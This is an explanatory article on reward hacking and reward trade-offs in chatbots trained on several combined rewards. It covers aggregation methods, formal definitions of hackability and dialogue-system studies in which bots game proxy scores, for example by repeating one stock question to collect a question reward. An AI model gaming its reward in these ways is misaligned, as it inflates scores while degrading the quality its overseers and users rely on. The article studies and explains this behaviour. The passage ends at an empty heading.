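# Reward hacking and reward trade-offs in chatbots trained on several conversational qualities at once

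## How a chatbot is trained on several qualities at once

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text converses poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of an untuned Llama 3.1 model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text and ends with a note on the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

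That score usually has to stand for several qualities at once. Developers want replies that are accurate and safe, and they may also want them short or warm. These qualities can conflict. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) listed the rewards then in use for different kinds of dialogue system, which favored few turns per session for a question-answering bot but many for a social chatbot. When developers combine such qualities into one score, it can rise because the replies have improved. It can also rise because the system exploits a flaw in how the score is calculated, usually called reward hacking, or because it gives up one quality to gain another, usually called a reward trade-off.

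### Policy, reward and penalty

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule being trained. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible reply y to a prompt x. The *reward* r(x, y) is a number assigned to that reply. Lambert points out that the chatbot setting is much simpler than that of a robot or a game, where each action changes what happens next. In the standard chatbot set-up, the prompts come from a fixed collection, and the whole reply counts as one action and receives one reward.

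For some qualities a short program can compute the reward, for instance by checking a sum or counting words. For others developers prompt a second language model to grade the reply (a *model judge*), or they train a *reward model*. To do that they show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a network whose scores predict the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

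$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When a reward model gives two replies equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one reply scores a point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The scores have no natural zero or unit, which becomes a problem only when someone adds them to other scores.

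A reward model is reliable only for replies like those that people compared. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

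where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price. In practice a program estimates the divergence from the policy's own replies, by averaging the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. A reply that is now eight times as likely as before contributes ln 8, or about 2.1; with β at 0.1 it must earn 0.21 more reward to be worth the move. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026. It limits how far a policy can go in pursuit of a faulty score, but it does nothing to correct the score.

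### From several scores to one

Suppose a company trains a help-desk bot. Sometimes the bot cannot give good advice until it knows more, so the company rewards two things: accuracy (is the advice right?) and questioning (does the reply ask something useful?). Each is a *reward component*, and a reply's scores form a list, or vector, [r₁, r₂, …, r_K] for K components. The optimiser needs a single number. The rule that produces it is the *aggregation*, and the commonest is a *weighted sum*:

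$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)$$

The weights w are fixed in advance. Checklists for model judges work the same way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard form. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the program adds up the weights of those met, with negative weights for faults. It then divides the total by the sum of the positive weights and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

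Several of the cases below use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of replies to one prompt, and the method compares each with the rest. A reply's *advantage* is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Say a user writes that her laptop will not charge and the help-desk bot produces four replies, with both weights set to 1.

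| Reply | Accuracy | Questioning | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, no question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good question, no advice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right advice and a good question | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean total is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives the last column. Training on this group does what the company hoped, but the two middling replies get the same advantage even though one gives advice and the other doesn't. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *profile aliasing*. Different lists of scores can add up to the same total, and since GRPO computes advantages from the total, the update doesn't reflect the difference.

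### Hacking, trade-off and faulty aggregation

If the help-desk bot's total reward has gone up after some weeks of training but customers are complaining, there are at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different fix.

The bot may have started to end every reply with "Could you tell me more about the problem?" If the questioning component only checks whether a reply contains a question, every reply now gets full marks for questioning, even though the stock question helps nobody. This is *reward hacking*, in which a reward score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Fixing it requires a better way to score questioning.

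A *trade-off* occurs when a real gain in one quality causes a real loss in another. For example, a chatbot may learn to ask the questions a good technician would ask, while its advice becomes less accurate, perhaps because it spends its few sentences on the question and rushes the diagnosis. Both scores reflect the change correctly, and the company may even be content with it.

The remaining possibility is that the problem comes from adding the scores. With a harder fault, even the bot's best advice may earn only partial marks. Suppose two replies give advice worth 0.7 and 0.6 and ask nothing. Two others ask one good question and give no advice, so each earns 0 for accuracy and 1 for questioning. The totals are 0.7, 0.6, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −0.70, −1.26, +0.98 and +0.98, so training pushes the bot away from advice and towards questions. Both component scores are correct, yet the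 company would rank the replies with advice above those with questions. Yuan and colleagues call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking* and distinguish it from the ordinary kind because it can happen even when every component is valid. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also proves that some common ways of combining scores favour the secondary behaviour even where a single reply could satisfy both scores.

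The example also shows a side effect of GRPO's division. The totals differ by at most 0.4, but dividing by their small standard deviation (0.18) produces advantages about as large as those in the table. Lambert describes the same bias in groups where nearly every reply is right or nearly every reply is wrong. He adds that removing the division also has a drawback, because it weakens the signal from a rare correct reply among many failures.

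### Telling them apart

Hacking and a trade-off can look identical from the training scores alone, because the questioning score rises in both. The company can tell them apart with a *held-out measure*, a measure of quality that plays no part in the reward. For example, it could ask technicians to read a sample of replies and mark whether each contains a useful question. Suppose the questioning score has risen from 0.30 to 0.95. If the technicians found useful questions in 28% of replies before training and find them in 29% now, the bot has hacked the score. If they now find them in 90%, the gain is real, and a separate check of the advice will show how much worse the advice has become.

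Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a substitute. Lambert describes one in which researchers split the human comparisons in half and train two reward models, one to supply the reward and the other only to measure progress. The two scores rise together at first, but later the training score keeps rising and the other does not. Training past that point is *over-optimisation*, and the curves that researchers have measured for it come up again with composite reward models. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a system memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target. The second reward model has a weakness as a check, because it learned from the same raters. If they liked confident wrong answers, both models will score such answers highly.

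*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language-model agents, gives an example of why the total reward alone is a poor guide. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of five components: correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of its actions. Around training step 1302, the behavioural scores were still rising but accuracy was falling. The book presents this as its clearest case of reward hacking. Under the definitions above, that label depends on whether the agent had really become better grounded and less wasteful. If it had, the components were measuring what they were meant to measure, and the problem was how they were combined.

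No held-out measure of single qualities can settle whether a loss was an acceptable trade-off or the work of a bad aggregation. In both the gains and losses are real. To decide, one has to know which outcome the designers would have chosen, and which outcomes were available to them. A plot helps with the latter. Put accuracy on one axis and useful questioning on the other, both from held-out measures, and mark four versions of the help-desk bot:

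- A at (0.90, 0.20)
- B at (0.80, 0.60)
- C at (0.50, 0.85)
- D at (0.60, 0.50)

B is better than D on both axes, so there is no reason to prefer D. A, B and C form the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. Moving from B to C is therefore a trade-off, but ending up at D when B was within reach is a loss, regardless of how the total score changed. Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises without a matching movement of the chatbot's point on the plot.

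The weights determine which point on the front scores highest. With equal weights, B has the highest total, at 1.40 against 1.35 for C. Doubling the weight on questioning puts C ahead, 2.20 to 2.00. The trade-off also depends on which qualities are measured and over what period. Gao and colleagues argued that practical skills shorten a social chatbot's conversations at first, because users finish their tasks sooner, but lengthen them over months, because users come to trust it. If so, the apparent conflict between usefulness and engagement was partly an effect of measuring too soon.

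### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its average under the *proxy*, the reward actually used in training. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

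$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, any score that only detects questions ranks a bot that asks the stock question above one that occasionally asks good questions, while the other reward ranks the second bot higher.

The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the robot's proxy reward covers only the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0], the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy and strictly lower in true value. If the proxy covers only the attic, [1, 0, 0], cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together, although it is worth half as much. A reward can therefore sometimes leave things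 out safely, but here omitting one more room makes it hackable.

The margin vanishes for policies that choose at random, as a chatbot does when it samples a reply. Suppose two rewards agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Mixtures that use the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise form a scale from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and any other policy matches some point on that scale under each reward. If a policy matches 0.6 under the true reward and 0.4 under the proxy, the mixture at 0.5 scores lower than that policy under the true reward but higher under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. There is no such reversal only if every policy matches the same point under both rewards, in which case the rewards order all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or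 constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal.

The theorem sounds worse than it is, as the paper that proves it acknowledges. It counts a proxy as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even one that training never comes near. The definition also includes harmless reversals, where very good behaviour happens to earn a low proxy score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which starts from a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The paper's example is traffic control, where rewarding average speed leads self-driving cars to block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. For a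 chatbot, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning, so the test is whether training made the model worse. A bot that adds a pointless question to otherwise unchanged advice might pass, though most people would still say it had hacked its score.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why hacking should be common when many human criteria are combined into one number. What people want from a reply depends on many features, such as its truth, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses them into a score. Some replies that differ in ways people care about must then get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally. Among replies with the same score, training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to produce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*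 describes the same trade-off in checklist scoring, where a reply that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Wang and colleagues add that the policy and evaluator can also adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, which can entrench the blind spots they share. Their framework sorts known failures, and they call it a hypothesis, but its central step needs little defence because different combinations of scores can add up to the same total.

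## Early chatbots with hand-written rewards

The first chatbots trained on several rewards at once were small and often wrote broken English, and large language models have since replaced them. But developers wrote their rewards by hand, as formulas of a line or two, so it is easy to see what earned points and to redo the arithmetic.

### Success against time

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, worked on the kind of spoken agent that helps a user find a hotel or a restaurant. Such an agent keeps an estimate of what the user wants, because speech recognition often mishears. At every turn it picks an action, for instance asking for a price range or suggesting a hotel. At the end of the conversation it receives

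$$R = 20 \times \text{success} - T$$

where success is 1 if the agent met the user's requirements and 0 if it didn't, and T is the number of turns. The figures were conventional. Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, list the same formula in earlier work on restaurant search.

Over many conversations the average reward is 20p − T, where p is the success rate and T is now the average number of turns. Asking one more question before suggesting a hotel lowers the reward by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. The weights in a weighted sum thus determine how much of one quality the agent should give up for a unit of another. If success earned 47 points, an extra turn would need to raise the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and if it earned 14,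 by about 7.

Weighting success badly against dialogue length can make an agent behave badly even when the reward measures both correctly. In the Cambridge restaurant domain, the standard agent took 6.4 turns on average and succeeded 88.8% of the time. If success earned only 5 points and each turn lost one, that agent would average 5 × 0.888 − 6.4, or about −2, and an agent that hung up after one turn would score higher, at −1. Ultes and colleagues describe milder versions of the problem. If success earns too much, the agent has little reason to avoid irritating actions, such as asking the user to repeat something, as long as the conversation eventually succeeds. If success earns too little, the agent may suggest something unsuitable before it has found out what the user needs.

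One way to choose the weights is to train a separate agent for each candidate setting, but each agent needs many practice conversations. Ultes and colleagues instead trained one agent for all settings using *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which keeps the reward as a list of numbers and makes the weights an input to the policy. An ordinary learner of this type estimates Q(b, a), the total future reward it expects from action a when b is its estimate of what the user wants. Their learner estimated Q(b, a, w), where w is the weights. Before each practice conversation, a program drew w at random, and the agent learned from the reward weighted by w. After training, the researchers could set w to any value and see how the same agent behaved.

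The estimator was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value of an untried case from similar cases. It treated conversations with similar weights as more alike, so each conversation also informed the estimates for neighbouring settings. The search took 3,000 simulated conversations per domain, compared with 9,000 for training nine agents separately.

They tested nine settings, from a weight of 0.1 on success and 0.9 on length to the reverse. In each domain the success rate levelled off once success had enough weight, and they picked a setting by hand near that point. They then converted each choice into a success reward, keeping the penalty at 1 point per turn, and trained new agents on 4,000 conversations.

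| Domain | Chosen success reward | Success rate with 20 points | Turns with 20 points | Success rate with chosen reward | Turns with chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% | 6.4 | 86.2% | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% | 8.1 | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% | 8.5 | 65.7% | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% | 8.0 | 69.4% | 8.0 |
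| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% | 7.4 | 80.5% | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% | 7.5 | 54.6% | 8.7 |

All the differences in success rate are statistically significant. (The paper's text gives the two San Francisco domains the opposite weights from its results table, so it is unclear which of them had 47 points and which had 30.)

The new laptop agent succeeded ten percentage points more often than the agent trained on the old reward, but took 1.2 more turns. It also scores higher on the old reward, which weighted 1.2 turns the same as 6 points of success: 20 × 0.546 − 8.7 is 2.2, against 1.4 for the agent trained on that reward. The same holds in every domain except Cambridge restaurants. With televisions and San Francisco hotels, success rose with no visible increase in turns. The standard agents were therefore below the Pareto front, and changing the weights brought the agents closer to it. The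 paper doesn't discuss why, but the most likely reason is that 4,000 conversations were too few for the agent to learn the best policy for its reward, and a larger success reward was easier to learn from. If so, the weights affected both how well the agent learned and which behaviour it was trained towards, and a developer who tunes them by trial and error can't easily separate the two effects.

The shared estimator led Ultes and colleagues to put too little weight on success in the Cambridge restaurants domain. They found this out when they later trained separate agents for that domain and got a different success curve. They suspect the rule that the Gaussian process used to judge similarity, and they note that a minimum weight on success would have caught the mistake. All the users were simulated, and the researchers set each trade-off between success and number of turns by looking at a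 curve, without asking callers how many turns a successful search was worth.

Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, later added a measure of how users feel about the conversation. They scored *interaction quality* from 1 to 5 with a classifier trained on expert ratings of 200 calls to a bus information line. They rescaled this score to run from 0 to 20, like the success reward, and varied the weights between the two while still subtracting 1 point per turn. With all the weight on quality, the agent succeeded in 78% of simulated conversations and had an average quality score of 2.58, compared with 90% and 1.96 with all the weight on success. When quality had more weight, the agent more often confirmed what it had heard, whereas with more weight on success it often used the same turn to request another piece of information. The quality score is a weak check,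 however, because the same classifier produced both the reward and the test result.

They also tried a *gate*, which pays the weighted sum only if the conversation succeeds:

$$R = \text{success} \times (w_{s} r_{s} + w_{q} r_{q}) - T$$

Here r_s and r_q are the success and quality rewards, and w_s and w_q are their weights. With the gate, an agent can't earn points for a pleasant conversation that fails. Quality scores were higher with the gate at every setting, which Ultes and Maier tentatively attribute to the removal of noise from failed conversations. That explanation calls for caution because the formulas with and without the gate are identical when all the weight is on success, yet the quality scores there were 2.31 with the gate and 1.96 without it, one of the largest gaps in the comparison. One policy learned all the settings together, so the gate could have helped through training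 at other weights, but the gap could also be chance variation between training runs.

### Rewards for small talk

Unlike a restaurant search, a casual chat has no success or failure to reward. As an early substitute, Li and others added up weighted scores for ease of answering (0.25), information flow (0.25) and coherence (0.5). Cuayáhuitl and colleagues, who describe this reward, remark that nobody knew whether it agreed with human judgements of a conversation.

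Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, first posted in 2019, did ask people to judge. They started from a chatbot called VHRED, trained on 109,000 casual conversations from Reddit, and wrote five rewards for it:

- *Sentiment*: a program that predicts which emojis would suit a text scores the reply, and happier emojis earn more.
- *Questions*: a reply earns a reward if it contains both a question word and a question mark.
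- *Repetition*: the bot loses points for reusing words from its earlier turns, except for question words and very common words.
- *Similarity*: another network turns the user's words and the bot's reply into vectors, and the reply earns more the closer together they lie.
- *Toxicity*: a classifier trained on 160,000 online comments estimates how likely the reply is to be toxic, and the bot loses points accordingly.

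Each hand-written reward is a crude proxy for something people value in conversation. For instance, the reward for asking questions is based on research on active listening, but it doesn't measure whether the bot responds to what the user said.

For practice the bot talked to a fixed copy of itself. Each conversation began with a sentence from the Reddit data and ran for three turns on each side, because longer ones tended to drift into nonsense. Saleh and colleagues compared two main ways of learning from the rewards. REINFORCE, a standard method, treats each word as an action. It minimises

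$$-R_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where a_t is the word the bot chose, s_t is the conversation so far and R_t is the reward that followed. A high reward makes all the words that led to it likelier. This is a blunt way to learn, because the bot chooses every word from a vocabulary of 20,000 and the reward may depend on something that happened several sentences earlier.

Their own method, VHRL, makes use of an intermediate step in VHRED. Before that network writes a reply, it draws a vector z that represents the reply as a whole, and then it chooses words to fit. VHRL applies the reward to both choices:

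$$-\big(\alpha R_t \ln p(z_t \mid s_t) + \beta R_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid z_t, s_t)\big)$$

Here a_t stands for all the words of the reply, and α and β set how strongly the reward acts on each level. The bot can therefore learn which kinds of reply work, as well as which words. Both methods raised sentiment and reduced toxicity about equally well. VHRL did better at reducing repetition and increasing similarity, which depend on the whole sentence.

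### The repeated question

REINFORCE scored higher than VHRL on the question reward by learning to ask the same question over and over. That question had a question word and a question mark, so it earned the reward every time.

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, for two studies. The workers chatted with each bot for at least three turns, and longer if they liked. They rated the conversation from 1 to 7 on overall quality, fluency, diversity and *contingency*, how much the bot's replies depended on what the user had said. One study compared bots that had each learned from a single reward.

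| Reward | REINFORCE, total rating | VHRL, total rating | REINFORCE, chat length | VHRL, chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

The bot with one question had the lowest rating of the ten, 9.80. Its diversity score was 2.45, while every other bot scored at least 3.67. VHRL, trained on the same reward, had the highest rating. In the sample conversations it asked about hobbies, then life, then music. The reward was just as easy to cheat in both cases, and VHRL got better ratings partly because it was worse at maximising the score. Its success is poor evidence that the reward was sound, since longer training or a better optimiser might have led it to the same trick.

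People also talked longest to the bot they rated lowest. Its average chat length was 12.98, compared with 11.68 for VHRL on the same reward. Perhaps people felt obliged to keep answering, or were curious whether it would say anything else. If Saleh and colleagues had used chat length as their only held-out measure, the lowest-rated bot would have ranked first. Their results for the repeated question are a good reason to doubt their suggestion that VHRL had the longest chats in the other study because users were more interested and engaged.

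The similarity reward, which was meant to keep the bot's replies relevant to the user, may also have failed, though the paper doesn't call this hacking. VHRL earned more of the reward than REINFORCE did, but workers rated VHRL lower on contingency (2.22 against 2.73), and its rating was the lowest of the ten. An untuned Transformer, a different type of network included for comparison, also had a high similarity score and poor contingency ratings. A bot can stay close to the user's words without responding to them, for instance by asking the user's own question back. The ratings have no error bars, so this is only a suspicion.

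The gain on toxicity looks more reliable. Saleh and colleagues also counted swear words in the bots' replies to 10,000 test sentences. The original VHRED swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two-thirds. Counting swear words is a cruder measure than the toxicity classifier, but the count was not part of the reward.

### Would more rewards have prevented it?

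Saleh and colleagues proposed combining all five rewards. They argued that some of the rewards conflict, and that a combination of conflicting rewards is harder to exploit than any one alone, an idea they took from a textbook chapter on multi-objective optimisation. Another reason was that an overlapping team, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), had found in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* that training on a single metric could leave a chatbot with lower human ratings than it had before any reward training.

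They put each reward on a common scale, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then added them up:

$$R = 0.15\,\text{sentiment} + 0.25\,\text{question} + 0.5\,\text{repetition} + 0.05\,\text{similarity} + 0.05\,\text{toxicity}$$

Higher scores for repetition and toxicity mean less of each. A one-standard-deviation increase in the questioning score adds half as much to the reward as the same increase in the repetition score. Repeating one question therefore raises the reward only if the questioning score rises by more than twice as many standard deviations as the repetition score falls.

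There is good reason to expect this combination to discourage this trick, because one of the added rewards penalises repetition and has the largest weight. The number of rewards matters little. The toxicity reward doesn't stop a bot from asking "What do you do for fun?" at every turn, because the question is polite. Adding rewards of that kind makes the question reward a smaller part of the total, but a bot still gains by collecting it if it loses nothing elsewhere. The repetition penalty also ignores question words and very common words, so a bot could repeat a question made up entirely of those, perhaps "What do you do?", at every turn without being penalised.

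The other human study compared six bots. All but the Transformer and VHRED had learned from the five rewards together.

| Bot | Total | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Ψ, the method from the 2019 paper by Jaques and others | 11.17 | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.44 |
| VHRL with its two levels trained separately | 12.24 | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.14 |
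| Transformer, no reward training | 12.36 | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 11.28 |
| REINFORCE | 13.84 | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 11.60 |
| VHRED, no reward training | 14.27 | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 10.94 |
| VHRL | 14.49 | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 12.84 |

REINFORCE no longer collapsed, but it was still rated lower than the VHRED model it started from. Its replies were less toxic and more positive, and Saleh and colleagues present the lower rating as a trade-off for these improvements. However, almost all of the drop was in diversity, which fell from 4.43 to 3.67, while REINFORCE matched VHRED on quality and scored higher on contingency. Diversity fell even though half of the reward was supposed to prevent repetition. The bot may have become monotonous in ways that the repetition score didn't detect, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

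VHRL was the only reward-trained bot to score higher than VHRED, by 14.49 to 14.27 on a total that can run from 4 to 28. The 0.22 margin is about a twentieth of a point on each seven-point scale. The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests for the ratings. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the 2019 work, gives a rough idea of the noise. Mechanical Turk workers also rated its chatbots on seven-point scales, and with 45 raters per bot, the totals over five scales had 95% intervals of around ±1.8. For four scales and 100 raters, that would be about ±0.9, roughly four times the margin. Each worker rated several bots, which may have made the comparison more precise than this, but without a test there is no reason to treat the two scores as different.

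Comparing totals across the two studies doesn't reliably support the claim, even though REINFORCE scored 9.80 with the question reward alone and 13.84 with all five. The single-reward study included neither VHRED nor any bot trained on the combination, so we can't tell whether its raters were equally generous. The totals also seem to be calculated differently. In the combined study, each total is the sum of the four ratings, apart from rounding. In the single-reward study, the printed totals are all between 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the sum, and the paper doesn't explain why. For REINFORCE on questions, for example, the ratings add up to 11.23, but the printed total is 9.80. If we use the sums instead, the bot that repeated a question still comes last in its study, so the hack is not in doubt, but the comparison between the studies changes. The total for VHRL trained on questions alone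 rises from 14.14 to 15.48, above the 14.49 for VHRL trained on all five rewards. The question-only bot also scored higher on each of the four ratings.

These results are consistent with the narrow claim that the five-part reward kept REINFORCE from scoring well by repeating one question. To show that combined rewards resist hacking in general, the researchers would have had to train bots on one, two, three or more rewards with equal effort and have the same raters judge them all. Later researchers ran tests closer to this, with composite reward models and with language models as graders.

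### Single and combined rewards in recorded chats

Jaques and colleagues trained single-reward and combined-reward bots with the same method, so their results bear more directly on the question. Their bots learned from recorded conversations instead of practising against a copy of themselves. They put various chatbots online, collected 45,179 exchanges with users after filtering, and looked for signs that people were enjoying themselves. From 30 candidate rewards, they chose eight that scored higher for replies that users had upvoted. These included laughter and positive sentiment from the user, similarity between the two sides of the conversation, and questions from the bot. They left out conversation length because it was no higher for upvoted replies.

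The comparison used two starting models, plain VHRED and a version with extra training in sentiment and meaning. Workers rated each bot on five scales, for a total score of 5 to 35. All the bots in this table used the same learning method.

| Starting model | Before reward training | Single rewards, lowest to highest | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED | 16.03 | 12.05 to 15.48 | 11.30 |
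| VHRED with extra training | 18.59 | 12.43 to 15.40 | 14.67 |

Every single-reward bot scored below its starting model, as the 2019 paper had led Saleh and colleagues to expect. The combined bots did too, and there is no sign that combining rewards helped. With plain VHRED, the combined bot scored below all eight single-reward bots. With the better starting model, it scored among them, almost level with the bot that learned only to ask questions, at 14.71. The exact order doesn't mean much, because the intervals are wide (between about ±1.4 and ±2.3) and the single-reward and combined bots may have had different raters. Still, if combining rewards offered real protection, it should have shown some advantage in at least one of these studies.

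The team chose rewards that were higher for replies people liked, at least among replies that existing chatbots had given. Training on each reward still led to conversations that people liked less, which is reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Jaques and colleagues give a more modest explanation for part of the loss. The largest drop was in diversity, and they suspect that, with so few recordings, the bots settled on a small range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

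They also clearly show a combined reward being exploited. Batch Q, a standard learner with no KL penalty, was trained on the same weighted mixture of rewards as the others. In the sample conversation, it fills every turn with questions and runs to the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Its total rating was 8.70, compared with 16.03 for VHRED. Its diversity rating was 1.15 on a scale that starts at 1, even though 30% of the mixture's weight went to avoiding repetition. The reward was only part of the cause. A learner that can't try out its replies tends to overestimate the value of those missing from its recordings, so Batch Q was also optimizing for rewards that didn't exist.

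Adding a KL penalty made the replies readable again and raised the total to 12.18 with one learning method and 11.30 with another, both still below the earlier 16.03.

One of the combined bots did produce the reactions it was rewarded for. People who talked to the bot rated 11.30 laughed more and wrote more positively than people who talked to plain VHRED. On the paper's standardised measure of these reactions, it scored 0.25, against −0.04 for VHRED. But users rated its quality lower, at 1.98 against 2.65 for VHRED. With the better starting model, the difference in reactions was much smaller, 0.03 against −0.05. Whether the 11.30 bot hacked its reward depends on what the reward was for. If the aim was to put users in a cheerful mood, the bot succeeded but lost some quality, which is a trade-off. But Jaques and colleagues had chosen laughter and positive words as signs of a good conversation.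 If that was the aim, the bot hacked its reward, because it increased those signs while making the conversation worse.

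## Composite reward models and the point where a higher score stops helping

The results from recorded chats suggest that a reward can be a good guide at first and a bad one later. Researchers measured where this change happens, first for a single reward model and then for composites, which combine several.

### Over-optimising a single reward model

Finding the turning point requires measuring the quality of replies at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model's scores as the truth instead of asking people each time. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against a proxy and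 tracked the gold scores of its replies.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm than GRPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the chatbot unchanged: it writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

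$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

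Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus noise, choosing replies with high proxy scores partly selects those whose noise happens to be high. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy, but under the paper's assumptions about the noise, it still rises. For it to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the replies that training moves towards. The paper's example is length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model learns to prefer length and keeps preferring it after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen chatbots give very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

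Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warned that the finding might depend on their settings, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) cites it as evidence that the penalty alone doesn't prevent reward hacking.

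The formulas are now mostly of historical interest. They describe GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that they may break down for systems that can actively manipulate a reward model. The rise and fall is still standard teaching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, illustrates it with schematic curves and tells developers to check the final system against held-out human judgements. The gold model can't replace those judgements because it may share mistakes with the proxies, and the set-up leaves out the errors that human raters make.

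### Proxy points for two rewards

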